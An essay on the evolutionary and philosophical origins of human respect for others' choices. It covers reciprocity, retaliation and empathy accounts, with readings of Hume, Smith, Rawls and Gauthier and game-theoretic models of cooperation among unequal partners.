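# Where human respect for other people's choices came from: reciprocity, retaliation and property, or empathy

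## What has to be explained: respecting a choice is not the same as caring for a person

Respect for autonomy means letting other people's choices settle what happens in their own affairs, even when another option seems better for them. People do this often. When friends marry badly or waste their savings, people could sometimes prevent it, but they mostly just give advice. Philosophers have long argued about when people ought to show such restraint. Where the disposition came from is a separate question, which biologists, anthropologists and psychologists now study too. One explanation is that our ancestors lived among rough equals who could hit back, withhold help or leave if someone overrode their choices. A second is that the disposition came from empathy and the human ability to work out what other people want. A third is that it began with joint work among partners who needed each other.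 Since 2022 the disagreement has also figured in arguments about artificial intelligence, because an AI system that never depended on people would lack the history described in the first explanation.

The word "respect" can also mean admiration or good manners. *The Ethical Foundations of Being Respected as a Citizen* (Liu and Zhou, 2025) puts the granting of choice at the core of respect and treats the loss of choice as coercion. The question of origin is about respect in this sense.

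### A hunter, a hill and a spear

Suppose a man in a small camp of hunter-gatherers decides to hunt alone on a steep hill where rocks come loose after rain. His friend thinks the plan is foolish. The friend can let him go without arguing. He can remind him of the last man who broke a leg there, and let him go if that doesn't change his mind. Or he can hide the man's spear before dawn to stop him from going.

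A friend can argue with the hunter and still respect his autonomy, as long as he argues honestly and leaves the decision to the hunter. Hiding the spear is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it. A person's act or omission must interfere with someone else's liberty or autonomy, he must act without that person's consent, and he must do so only because he believes it will improve that person's welfare or in some way promote that person's interests, values or good. Hiding the spear for the hunter's own good meets all three. A friend who hides it because he wants help mending a hut is also controlling the hunter, but not for the hunter's own good, so this is not paternalism. A friend who invents a leopard on the hill goes beyond arguing, because the encyclopedia counts lying among the clear cases of interference.

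Some cases are harder to classify. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who fears that her husband may kill himself hides her sleeping pills from him. It is unclear whether she has limited his liberty at all, because the pills are hers. The hunter's case is clearer because he owns the spear.

Beneficence is acting to make another person better off, by whatever standard the helper uses. A beneficent friend and a respectful friend usually do the same things. Both will sharpen a hunter's spear when he asks, so ordinary kindness is little evidence of which disposition a person has. The two friends act differently when they think the hunter is choosing badly and they have the power to stop him.

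Even then it matters what the hunter knows. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge who can't be warned because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with his ends. A friend who hides the spear is correcting a mistake about means if the hunter wants meat and the hill has no game. But if the hunter wants to go because he prizes hunting alone on hard ground, the friend is putting his own values in place of the hunter's. Autonomy is hardest to respect when the hunter knows all about the rocks and still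 wants to go.

### Why concern for the hunter can be a reason to hide the spear

If the friend is full of empathy, what follows depends on what "empathy" means, because researchers use the word for abilities that can exist without one another. Singer (2025) distinguishes three of them in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. Theory of mind is the capacity to represent what someone else believes, wants and intends. Shared feeling, which Singer simply calls empathy, is an emotional state that resembles another person's. It arises from observing or imagining the other person's state, and whoever feels it knows that it came from the other person. Empathic concern, or compassion, is feeling for a person rather than with them, and it includes a motive to relieve their need.

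In the work that Singer reviews, people who are good at theory of mind do not reliably share feelings strongly. People with psychopathy have intact theory of mind but share feelings only weakly. Many autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind, yet researchers find no deficit in shared feeling once they control for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions.

A friend with all of these abilities may still take the spear. He knows that the hunter badly wants to go, and may share some of the excitement, but he is concerned for the hunter and wants him to come home able to walk. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, argues from several decades of laboratory work that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. If so, a concerned friend gives weight to the hunter's choice only as far as it serves that welfare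 or forms part of it.

An experiment by Sibicky and colleagues (1995), in *Empathy and Helping*, fits this reading. The 84 participants encountered a person in immediate distress and were told either to observe the situation or to imagine the person's feelings. According to Batson, helping brought a short-term benefit, but for half of the participants it also risked harming the person in the long term. In that half, he reports, participants who had been led to feel concern helped less. Their concern followed the person's longer-term interests. Declining to help is milder, though, than blocking someone's plan, as in the case of the hidden spear.

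In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson studied 100 five-year-olds and found that they overrode a request for chocolate and gave fruit snacks instead if the chocolate would make the recipient sick. They did not give carrots instead, even when the chocolate would do the same harm. Apparently the children would override a request for the sake of health, but only if the substitute was not too different from what the recipient wanted. This is mostly paternalism about means, since the recipient doesn't want to get sick either. *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, a study of 502 children between three and twelve, likewise defines paternalistic helping as putting a person's ultimate goal ahead of their request.

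Batson concludes that concern for strangers is an extension of parental care. He and his colleagues had undergraduate women read a newspaper article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a serious leg injury. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. One experiment with four versions of a story is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but if the claim is right, it is hard to derive respect from concern. Parents often overrule small children, and usually should, so concern that grew out of parental care would not by itself keep anyone from overruling a grown man's decision to climb a hill.

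A defender of empathy can answer that running your own life is part of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, in which case overriding him may not make him better off at all. Mill thought a man's own way of laying out his existence was best "because it is his own mode". A friend who believed this would leave the spear alone out of concern for the hunter, but his concern did not give him that belief. An account of the origin of respect has to explain how someone gets from wanting the hunter to do well to thinking that the hunter's doing well includes making his own decisions.

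### Why it evolved, how it works now and whether it is right

Several different explanations of why the friend left the spear alone may all be true. Perhaps he felt that taking it would be an insult. That feeling would be part of the proximate cause, the psychological mechanism that produces the behaviour now. Ancestors who left other people's spears alone may also have raised more children than those who did not. That would be the ultimate cause, the reason natural selection favoured the disposition. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, call these the "how" and the "why" questions about human morality. Both need answers, and according to *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, writers on the evolution of cooperation have often confused the two. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would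 drop the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it both for a trait's history and for its adaptive function. The complaint is fair, but the term is clear enough as a name for the reason selection favoured a trait.

Neither kind of cause settles whether the friend was right to leave the spear. A disposition that people ought to have could have begun in fear of the neighbours, and one that began in tenderness could make them meddlesome. Followers of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, hold that denying an adult his own decisions treats him as a mere means to his own good. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, allow paternalism where it does more good than harm.

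Respect for autonomy can be sincere even if it arose because it benefited the people who showed it, since the evolutionary cause of a behaviour is different from the motive behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's reproduction and raises another's, whatever the intention. Psychological altruism concerns the motive, and natural selection can produce helpful behaviour by giving people a sincere motive to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* describes two ways this could happen. Selection may produce concern that people direct only at kin and at those likely to return the help. Or, where people rarely meet outsiders, it may produce a less discriminating concern, because working out who deserves help would take more effort than it saves. Someone who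 posts a cheque for children in Darfur may be acting on that second kind of concern, much as people still like fatty food although it no longer benefits them.

The same reasoning applies to the spear. A man who never thinks of taking it doesn't have to work out each time whether the owner would notice and how the owner would respond. His restraint may have spread because owners did notice, but it can still be entirely sincere. The encyclopedia cautions that, for any account of this kind, showing how a motive could have evolved is much easier than showing that it did evolve that way. Values that people reach by moral reflection within a culture may explain part of the behaviour instead.

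### Games, payoffs and stability

Claims about which behavior was beneficial need a way to measure gains and losses, and game theory provides one. A game is a situation in which what each party gets also depends on what the others do, and a strategy is a rule for acting in it. A payoff is a number for what a party gets. In evolutionary work it usually stands for reproductive success rather than pleasure or profit. Suppose two camp-mates can each leave the other's plans alone or override them. If both leave each other alone, each gets 2. If either overrides the other's plans, they quarrel, lose the day and get 1 each. The numbers come from an abstract example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002); the camp is an illustration. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person whose options label the rows.

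| | Other leaves alone | Other overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves alone** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Overrides** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual restraint is one, because anyone who starts overriding drops from 2 to 1. Mutual overriding is also one, because someone who stops while the other continues still gets 1. But this second equilibrium is fragile. Suppose a small fraction ε of people in a large camp of overriders begin to leave others alone. Overriders still average 1. The newcomers get 2 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + ε, so restraint spreads.

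An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, resists this sort of invasion. Once it is common, no rare alternative can outcompete it. Write π(A | B) for the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or the two are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). Restraint is an ESS because it earns 2 against a restrained person, while overriding earns only 1. Overriding is not an ESS, because both strategies earn 1 against an overrider and restraint does better against a restrained person. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the concept into wide use in 1973 with a paper on animal fights, and contests between owners and intruders became one of its main applications. "Evolution" here can also mean the spread of customs, but the payoffs then need another interpretation.

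Restraint is the best reply in this table only because interfering leads to a quarrel. Suppose one of the two men is too weak to quarrel and has no allies, and the stronger man can send him to hunt wherever suits the stronger man best. If this is worth 3 to the stronger man, and leaving the weak man alone is still worth 2, restraint is no longer the stronger man's best reply.

### Three accounts, and the person who cannot hit back

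On the bargaining account, respect for autonomy arose because others could retaliate, withhold cooperation or leave. Leaving can matter as much as fighting. If a man kept hiding his friends' spears, they would soon stop hunting with him. Baumard and colleagues explain human fairness by partner choice, a form of selection in which individuals leave bad partners for better ones.

On the empathy account, respect arose from sharing other people's feelings and understanding what they want. Batson traces the altruism that empathic concern produces to parental care, because he does not think reciprocity, kinship or selection between groups can explain it. In an exchange with Batson, the primatologist Frans de Waal found the parental origin convincing but replied that care for unrelated adults would still have needed some survival advantage to spread. If de Waal is right, empathy could be what moves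 people to respect others' choices (the proximate cause), and bargaining could be why that respect evolved (the ultimate cause). The two accounts would then compete only over the ultimate cause.

According to the interdependence account, respect for other people's choices began in joint work, where partners needed each other and came to see each other as equals. As in the bargaining account, people mattered to one another's survival, but the threat of punishment is less important here than the partners' view of themselves as equals.

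All three accounts predict respect among healthy adult hunters in the same camp, so watching them does little to show which account is right. The accounts differ about a person who cannot retaliate, whose help nobody needs and whose departure would be no loss. David Hume described a version of this case in the eighteenth century, with creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. If bargaining produced a form of respect that people adjust to the other's power, it should fade for such a person, and the stronger party should override his choices whenever that is convenient or seems kind. If empathy produced respect, weakness by itself should make no difference, provided the stronger party can still understand and feel for him. If respect came from interdependence, it should depend on partnership, so an injured hunter who has worked beside the others for years would keep it, while a stranger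 nobody could imagine working with would get little.

The later evidence tests this prediction, but a few cases of respect for the powerless would not refute the bargaining account. Bargaining could have produced an undiscriminating habit of respect, just as selection may have produced undiscriminating concern, and the habit would then extend to the powerless as a by-product. The account would be harder to defend if respect did not depend on power anywhere, or if it flourished in populations that had never known rough equality.

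Kindness to the weak is also easily mistaken for respect. In *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken objects to Baumard and colleagues that human fairness characteristically involves setting merit aside to help the needy, which partner choice does not readily explain. This is a serious point about beneficence, but giving a needy person food is not the same as respecting their decision. The relevant evidence would be a strong person who thinks a weaker one is choosing badly and could hide the spear without consequences, but leaves it where it is.

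## Hobbes, Hume and Smith: do we owe justice only to those who can resist?

Philosophers argued about people who cannot retaliate long before biologists did. They usually asked whether justice requires people to respect the lives, possessions and agreements of those too weak to defend them. Justice in this sense is narrower than respect for autonomy, but the two overlap. Taking a man's spear, for example, interferes with his property and with whatever he planned to do with it.

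### Hobbes on people who can all kill one another

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that although people differ in strength, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in practical judgement, which comes from experience. As evidence, he notes half-jokingly that nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most people, and that the best sign of an equal distribution is that everyone is content with his share. This conceit also gives people a motive to overrule one another.

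Hobbes argues that equality leads first to war. People of similar ability have similar hopes, so when two of them want something they can't both have, each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to come in force and take his crop, his freedom or his life. The safest course is to strike first and master as many people as possible. Overriding the other man never had a higher payoff than leaving him alone for the two camp-mates in the payoff table, but it can here, because a person who waits may be attacked first.

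In this condition everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, so nobody is secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". Hobbes argues that the rational way out is an exchange, in which each person gives up this right if others will too, and is content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Giving up a right means standing out of another person's way, which comes close to leaving the hunter's spear where it is. But the duty is conditional, because someone who gives up his right while others keep theirs makes himself prey. Promises hold only because people fear the consequences of breaking them, so Hobbes wants a common power that keeps everyone in awe. If he is right, rough equality alone does not produce restraint, and a bargaining account has to explain what enforced the terms among people who had no rulers.

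In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes also considers what would follow if someone had no equals. He derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, not from God's having created people or been good to them. If any man had possessed such power, he says, there would have been no reason for him not to rule and defend both himself and everyone else "according to his own discretion". Such a ruler need not be cruel, and he would protect people, but he would decide how. Other men gave up their claim to rule everyone because they could not enforce it, and he would have no such reason to give up his.

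Hobbes doubted that the war of all against all had ever extended across the whole world. But he said that people in many parts of America lived that way in his own time, and pointed to civil wars and to his readers' habit of locking their doors. His main argument is about what people have reason to agree to, so it does not depend on anyone having actually agreed.

### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume, in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public. He changes one condition of human life at a time and asks whether justice would still have a use. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them. A decent man who falls among ruffians may pick up any sword he finds, whoever owns it.

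In the case that bears most directly on the empathy account, Hume imagines people so kind that each cares as much about everyone else's interests as about his own. He says they would have no use for justice either, and each would trust all his interests to the discretion of the others. If one of them set out to do a friend a favour that hurt him more than it helped the friend, the friend would be the first to oppose it. So perfectly benevolent people would override one another's choices out of kindness. Hume sees no problem in this because he has removed every conflict of interest, but conflicts of judgement would remain. A hunter and a friend who wishes him as well as he wishes himself can still disagree about whether he should climb the hill, and they would need some rule about who decides.

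Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, and they could hold no right or property against us.

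He argues that society presupposes a degree of equality, but humans would simply command these creatures, who would have to obey and immediately give up anything humans wanted. The creatures would keep their possessions only with human permission, and only compassion would restrain how humans treated them. Rules of justice are useful because they prevent the trouble that follows when people break them. Taking what the creatures had would never cause such trouble, so the rules would be useless and would never arise.

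The weak step is the word "useless", because a rule against taking the creatures' possessions would be very useful to them. Hume's conclusion follows only if they are not part of the public whose benefit counts, and he leaves them out because they cannot resist. This reasonably explains why stronger parties would never adopt the rule. But in arguing that the creatures are owed nothing beyond gentleness, Hume assumes much of what he is trying to prove.

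The creatures lack rights because they have no part in the conventions that create rights, and no benefit from them, rather than because of any lack of mind. Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. Humans might therefore understand exactly what the creatures want, and feel for them, without recognising that they have any claim.

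Suppose one of the creatures has a spear and wants to hunt on the dangerous hill. A kind master might let it go, or he might take the spear away to keep the creature safe. Either would be gentle treatment. The creature could insist on going only if it had a claim, and on Hume's view it has none. Hume was writing about possessions, not risky plans, but absolute command would cover both.

Hume then says that this case is "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", and leaves it to others to decide how far animals possess reason. He adds that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans above barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same position towards Native Americans, and led them to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the comparison was mistaken. He certainly describes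 a failure of kindness, because humanity was supposed to protect those whom justice did not, and by his account the Europeans abandoned both.

Hume's third example is women. In many nations, he says, men reduce them to a similar slavery and make them incapable of owning property. Men acting together are everywhere strong enough to keep this up, but women commonly break up the men's alliance through "insinuation, address, and charms", and so come to share the rights of society. In this story, women gain rights because they have another kind of power, the ability to divide the men, and not because anyone recognises that they had a claim all along. The example fits the bargaining account well, though Hume is generalising and cites no particular case.

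Hume claims that usefulness is both the only origin of justice and the only foundation of its merit. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second. Hume also describes how rules of justice begin within families, spread to whole societies when families unite, and then extend across societies that deal with each other to their mutual advantage. He appeals to history, experience and reason to support this account, but he cites no history. Evidence could still support or undermine it. His separate theory that property rests on convention has a counterpart in later work on animal contests.

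### Smith and the resentment of people who cannot resist

Smith's account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) does not require the victim to have any power. When one man injures another, bystanders imagine themselves in the victim's place, share his resentment and approve of punishing the offender. Once the offender's passion has cooled, he comes to see himself as others see him and feels remorse, which Smith calls the most dreadful of all sentiments. Smith says that nature planted this consciousness of deserving punishment in people partly "to protect the weak".

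Murder shows that bystanders' resentment depends little on the victim. A dead man can neither retaliate nor feel anything, but Smith observes that people still feel on his behalf the resentment they think he ought to feel. If bystanders can do this for a dead man, they should also be able to do it for Hume's creatures, who are alive and feel resentment themselves.

Two doubts remain. First, Smith's neighbours run to defend or avenge the victim, so a weak man can still hit back through them. But everyone strong enough to help Hume's creatures belongs to the species that profits from their weakness. Second, Smith admits that people feel very little for someone with whom they have no particular connection, compared with what they feel for themselves. He relies on conscience to make up for this, but he thinks conscience develops from expecting other people's resentment. If the creatures' masters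 all excuse one another, it is hard to see how any of them would develop one.

Smith agrees with Hume that society cannot survive without justice, but he denies that this is why people care about it. He gives the example of a sentry sentenced to death under the laws of war for falling asleep on watch, because his carelessness could endanger the whole army. People may accept the sentence as necessary and still be glad to see him spared, but they would be outraged if a man who murdered his father escaped punishment. Smith concludes that concern for the public good cannot be what first moves them. He compares the mind to a watch, whose wheels keep time without intending to. This is nearly the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes, with God in the place of natural selection. Usefulness can then explain why people have a sense of justice, while shared resentment explains how it works.

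It is less clear whether shared resentment would protect a person's choices. Suppose a neighbour sees the friend hide the hunter's spear. Although taking property is one of the injuries on Smith's list, the neighbour may not side with the hunter, because the friend means well. Smith holds that bystanders who fully approve of a person's motives "can have no sort of sympathy with the resentment of the sufferer", however great the harm. His example is a condemned murderer who resents his judge. If the neighbour is just as worried about the loose rocks, he will approve of the friend's motive and find the hunter's anger unreasonable. He would side with the hunter only if he already thought it wrong to manage a grown man's life for him.

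Smith comes closer to that idea when he discusses people who refuse to be kind. If a man could easily relieve someone's misery and won't, his equals may blame him, advise him and try to persuade him, but for them to use force would be "the highest degree of insolence and presumption". They leave the choice to him even though they think he is choosing badly. That choice, however, concerns what he owes to others, not his own safety. Smith also limits the rule to equals, since he says a superior may sometimes compel those under his jurisdiction to treat each other decently. He means equality of standing, not strength, so a feeble man would have the same protection as a strong one. But Smith does not say how people came to see one another as having equal standing.

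### Rough equality in Rawls, Gauthier and Nussbaum

The American philosopher John Rawls took up Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called them the circumstances of justice. He held that questions of justice arise where goods are moderately scarce, people's aims conflict, and people are roughly equal, meaning similar enough in their powers that no one can dominate the rest. Rawls then asked what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Animals*, describes the choosers as rational agents who know the general truths of psychology and economics but not their own particular qualities, such as their intelligence. A strong man behind the veil does not know that he is strong, so he cannot use his strength to get better terms.

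The two parts of Rawls's theory fit together badly. Brian Barry's *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989) criticizes Rawls for moving between justice as a deal among those who can reciprocate and justice as protection against bad luck. Rawls says that "those who can give justice are owed justice", and he includes infants because they have that capacity even though they cannot use it yet. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog can't have a representative behind the veil of ignorance if a day-old infant can. Rawls's view of animals is close to Hume's. Rawls thinks people probably don't owe them strict justice, but that cruelty to them is wrong and that people owe them compassion and humanity.

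David Gauthier dropped the veil of ignorance in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers know their talents and what they could get without a deal, and they accept moral limits because cooperation under those limits leaves each of them better off. He also answers Hobbes's "Fool", who asks why people should keep an agreement once breaking it benefits them. Gauthier argues that people can partly read one another's dispositions, so those who reliably keep their word get more chances to cooperate. This gives a self-interested person a reason to become sincerely trustworthy, but only towards others who have something to offer and are trustworthy too. Gauthier accepts that his theory gives a stronger party no reason to refrain from coercing a much weaker one when it can gain most that way. He places animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality of this kind.

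Martha Nussbaum objects to this approach in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that social contract theories treat who chooses the principles and whom they are for as one question. If the choosers are rough equals looking for mutual advantage, people with serious disabilities are considered late, if at all, and as objects of charity. She starts instead from human dignity and asks what each person must be able to do and be to live a life worthy of it. For most adults, she wants governments to secure these abilities and let each person decide whether to use them. People should be able to eat well, for instance, but may choose to fast. This protects people's choices regardless of how strong they are, which neither Hume's gentleness nor Smith's sympathy clearly does.

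Contractarians have several replies. Rawls said only that having the capacity for justice is enough to be owed equal justice, and left open whether it is necessary. Carruthers, in *Contractualism and Character*, argues that some acts are seriously wrong because of what they reveal about the agent's character, even if they violate nobody's rights. This condemns a man who torments a dog, but it doesn't condemn a man who kindly runs a weaker person's life unless a readiness to control others is also a fault of character. A follower of Gauthier could reply that Nussbaum's appeal to dignity moves only those who already care about it, and that Gauthier wanted to give reasons to people who don't. That describes his aim fairly, but the reply still leaves a powerful man who doesn't care about dignity with no reason to respect a powerless one.

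This dispute is about what justifies respect for others, not where it came from. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, describes contractarianism, including that of Hobbes and Gauthier, as essentially an enterprise in moral justification. On this view, a norm is justified if self-interested people would agree to it because they gain more from having it than from doing without it. Nussbaum objects that this gives the wrong answer about what people owe to those who are weak or disabled. A hypothetical agreement between rational people cannot by itself have caused anything, so to turn Gauthier's argument into a history, someone would have to show that real people who respected their equals did better for it, and that the disposition spread as a result.

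Barry briefly treats Hume's conditions as a causal account of when moral constraints will restrain people. He finds their explanatory power impressive, since they would account for the killing and enslavement of defeated peoples, the near-extermination of native peoples by European settlers in North America and Australia, and how humans treat other animals. These cases are strong evidence that sympathy does not reliably restrain the powerful. They are weaker evidence on whether rough equality produces restraint, because power was unequal in all of them. They also involve killing, enslavement and cruelty, which kindness and respect for autonomy both forbid, so they cannot show whether a stronger party who is kind would respect the weaker party's choices.

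## Reciprocity from 1971: when it pays to give partners what they want

Fifteen years before Gauthier's book, Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, gave biologists a way to explain cooperation between people who are not relatives. Helping a non-relative puts the helper at a disadvantage, but the habit can still spread if people who receive help tend to return it later. Trivers used a model to show how natural selection can work against cheaters, who take help and give none. He applied the model to animals that clean parasites off other animals, the warning cries of birds, and people. In people, he argued, gratitude, trust, suspicion, sympathy, some kinds of guilt and anger at cheats are adaptations that regulate the exchange. So the bargaining account also includes sympathy, as one of the immediate causes of cooperation.

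### When returning favours is stable

Ten years later, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used a game called the prisoner's dilemma to work out when such exchanges are stable. In a simple version, two camp-mates each decide whether to do the other a favour. For each favour, the giver loses c and the receiver gains a larger amount, b.

| | Other helps | Other refuses |
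|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Refuses** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other man does, refusing saves c. If the two meet only once, both refuse and get nothing, although each would have got b − c if both had helped. They also refuse if they know how many times they will meet. Both will refuse at the last meeting, so neither has a reason to help at the one before it, and so on back to the first. Axelrod and Hamilton therefore assumed that neither man knows which meeting is the last, and that after each one they will meet again with probability w.

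Tit-for-tat is the strategy of helping at the first meeting and then doing whatever the other person did last time. Two people who follow it always help each other. They can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings on average, so each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who always refuses gets b from a tit-for-tat player at the first meeting and nothing after that. He does no better than the others if

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to **w ≥ c/b**.

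Axelrod and Hamilton showed that only one other rule needs checking, which is to alternate between refusing and then helping. It earns (b − wc)/(1 − w²) against tit-for-tat, and comparing that with (b − c)/(1 − w) gives the same condition.

Suppose a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3. Among tit-for-tat players, playing tit-for-tat does at least as well as refusing only if w, the chance of meeting again, is at least 1/3. When w is 1/2, a tit-for-tat player expects 4 points and a refuser gets 3. When w is 1/5, the tit-for-tat player expects only 2.5, so refusing is better.

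Axelrod also invited game theorists to submit strategies to a computer tournament of 200-move games. Tit-for-tat won against 14 rivals, one of which moved at random, and won again when 62 entries came in for a second round. But tit-for-tat is not quite an evolutionarily stable strategy. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always helps scores the same as they do, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance, and players who refuse to help can then exploit them. Mistakes are also a problem, because one accidental refusal sets off a string of retaliation.

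Universal refusal is also stable for any w, so reciprocity needs a way to start. Relatives might have been the first to help each other, or a few reciprocators might have met one another often enough. With c = 1, b = 3 and w = 0.9, reciprocators do better than the refusers around them if more than 1/21 of their dealings are with each other. But in the more recent simulations of *Super-additive cooperation*, where players could choose from a more flexible range of responses, repeated meetings made no meaningful difference. Players opened with small offers and returned less and less. So even when the c/b condition allows reciprocity to last, it may not evolve.

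### A partner who can return only half

The condition applies to each person separately, because each compares what he loses by helping with what he gets back. Suppose a strong man still loses 1 by helping a weak partner, who gains 3 but can return only 0.5. The strong man would need w to be at least 1/0.5, or 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. He loses a net 0.5 at every meeting, so meeting more often leaves him worse off. If the weak man loses 0.2 by helping, he would gladly continue at any w above 1/15, but he can't make the strong man do the same.

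"Weak" here means having little to give. A frail man who is the best tracker in the camp may be worth more to his partners than anyone else. Small favours can also continue where large ones would stop. If the strong man gives up only 0.1 each time he helps, a w of 0.2 is enough to keep him helping. So reciprocity between unequal partners can shrink to what the weaker one can return, and it ends only when he can return nothing.

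### From favours to wishes

A favour brings a return only if the person who receives it values it. Suppose a friend gives up a morning, worth 1 to him, to work for the hunter. He could sharpen the hunter's spear, which is worth 3 to the hunter. Or he could patch the hunter's hut, which the friend thinks is a disgrace. The hunter doesn't mind the hut as it is, so the repair is worth only 0.5 to him. If the hunter gives up 1 each time he helps back, he has reason to keep exchanging favours for sharpened spears when w is at least 1/3, but no reason at any w to do so for patched huts, so a friend who patches the hut loses a partner. Reciprocators therefore gain by finding out what their partners want, which takes some theory of mind, and providing it.

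This argument also needs the assumption that people return favours because they are pleased or grateful. The payoffs measure reproductive success, but nobody considers that before returning a favour. When what pleases people differs from what benefits them, a reciprocator will usually do better by pleasing them, at least if he needs the return soon. For example, a friend who keeps honey from a sick man to protect his health gets no thanks unless the man recovers and understands why the friend did it.

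Serving someone's wishes still differs from deferring to his choices. When the hunter sets off for the hill, he wants nobody to stop him, which isn't a request for a favour. Reciprocity gives his friend a reason to stop him, because a hunter with a broken leg can't return favours. A friend who expects to trade favours with him for years would lose more from a fall than a passing acquaintance would, so the friend has more reason to hide the hunter's spear.

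Reciprocity favours leaving the spear alone if the hunter minds being overruled as well as losing the hunt. Hiding the spear is then an injury he can retaliate for, and two men can each leave the other alone in return for the same treatment. The arrangement lasts under the same condition, w ≥ c/b, where c is now what a man gives up by not managing his neighbour and b is what he gains when his neighbour doesn't manage him. But this assumes that people resent being managed, even by someone who is right about the rocks. Reciprocity can more easily explain why others learned to accommodate that resentment than why people feel it, although a man known to make trouble when others manage him may have been managed less.

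### How much inequality cooperation survives

The example of the weak partner is a simple case of a more general result. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, studied a game in which n players each receive an income every round and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. Player i has income eᵢ and contributes a fraction xᵢ of it. Each contribution grows by a factor rᵢ, the player's productivity, and everyone then gets an equal share of the pot. Player i's payoff for the round is

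uᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼeⱼxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ.

Every productivity lies between 1 and n, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. In a single round nobody has a reason to contribute. If another round follows with probability w, everyone can have a reason to contribute everything, provided that each player with an income satisfies

(w/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The left side is what he would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what he saves by holding back now.

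With two players and productivities of 1.6, a token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens and each player gets 0.8. The giver therefore loses 0.2 and his partner gains 0.8. If their incomes are equal, the chance of another round, w, must be at least 0.2/0.8, which is c/b again. If their incomes differ, the richer player loses 0.2 for each token he contributes and gains 0.8 for each token his partner contributes, so w must be at least a quarter of the ratio of his income to his partner's. He can therefore hold no more than 80% of the total income even when another round is almost certain, and no more than two thirds when the chance of another round is one half.

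Hauser and colleagues prove that such a limit always exists, whatever the productivities. Below it, the outcome depends on who holds the larger share. The table applies their condition to the five combinations they tested. Where incomes were unequal, the ratio was three to one.

| A's share of income | Productivity of A and B | Lowest w at which both can have reason to contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
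| 50% | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 1.3 and 1.9 | none (it would have to be 1.11) |

Inequality makes cooperation easier when the more productive player is also richer, because he loses little by contributing and his partner gains a lot. If the less productive player is richer, his partner can't offer enough to make full contribution worthwhile for him.

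For the experiment, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, knowing both players' incomes and productivities. Gains were largest in pairs where the more productive player was richer, and most of these richer players gave the same fraction of their income as their partners did. When the less productive player was richer, he often matched only the number of tokens his partner gave, which was a much smaller fraction of his own income, and contributions were substantially lower.

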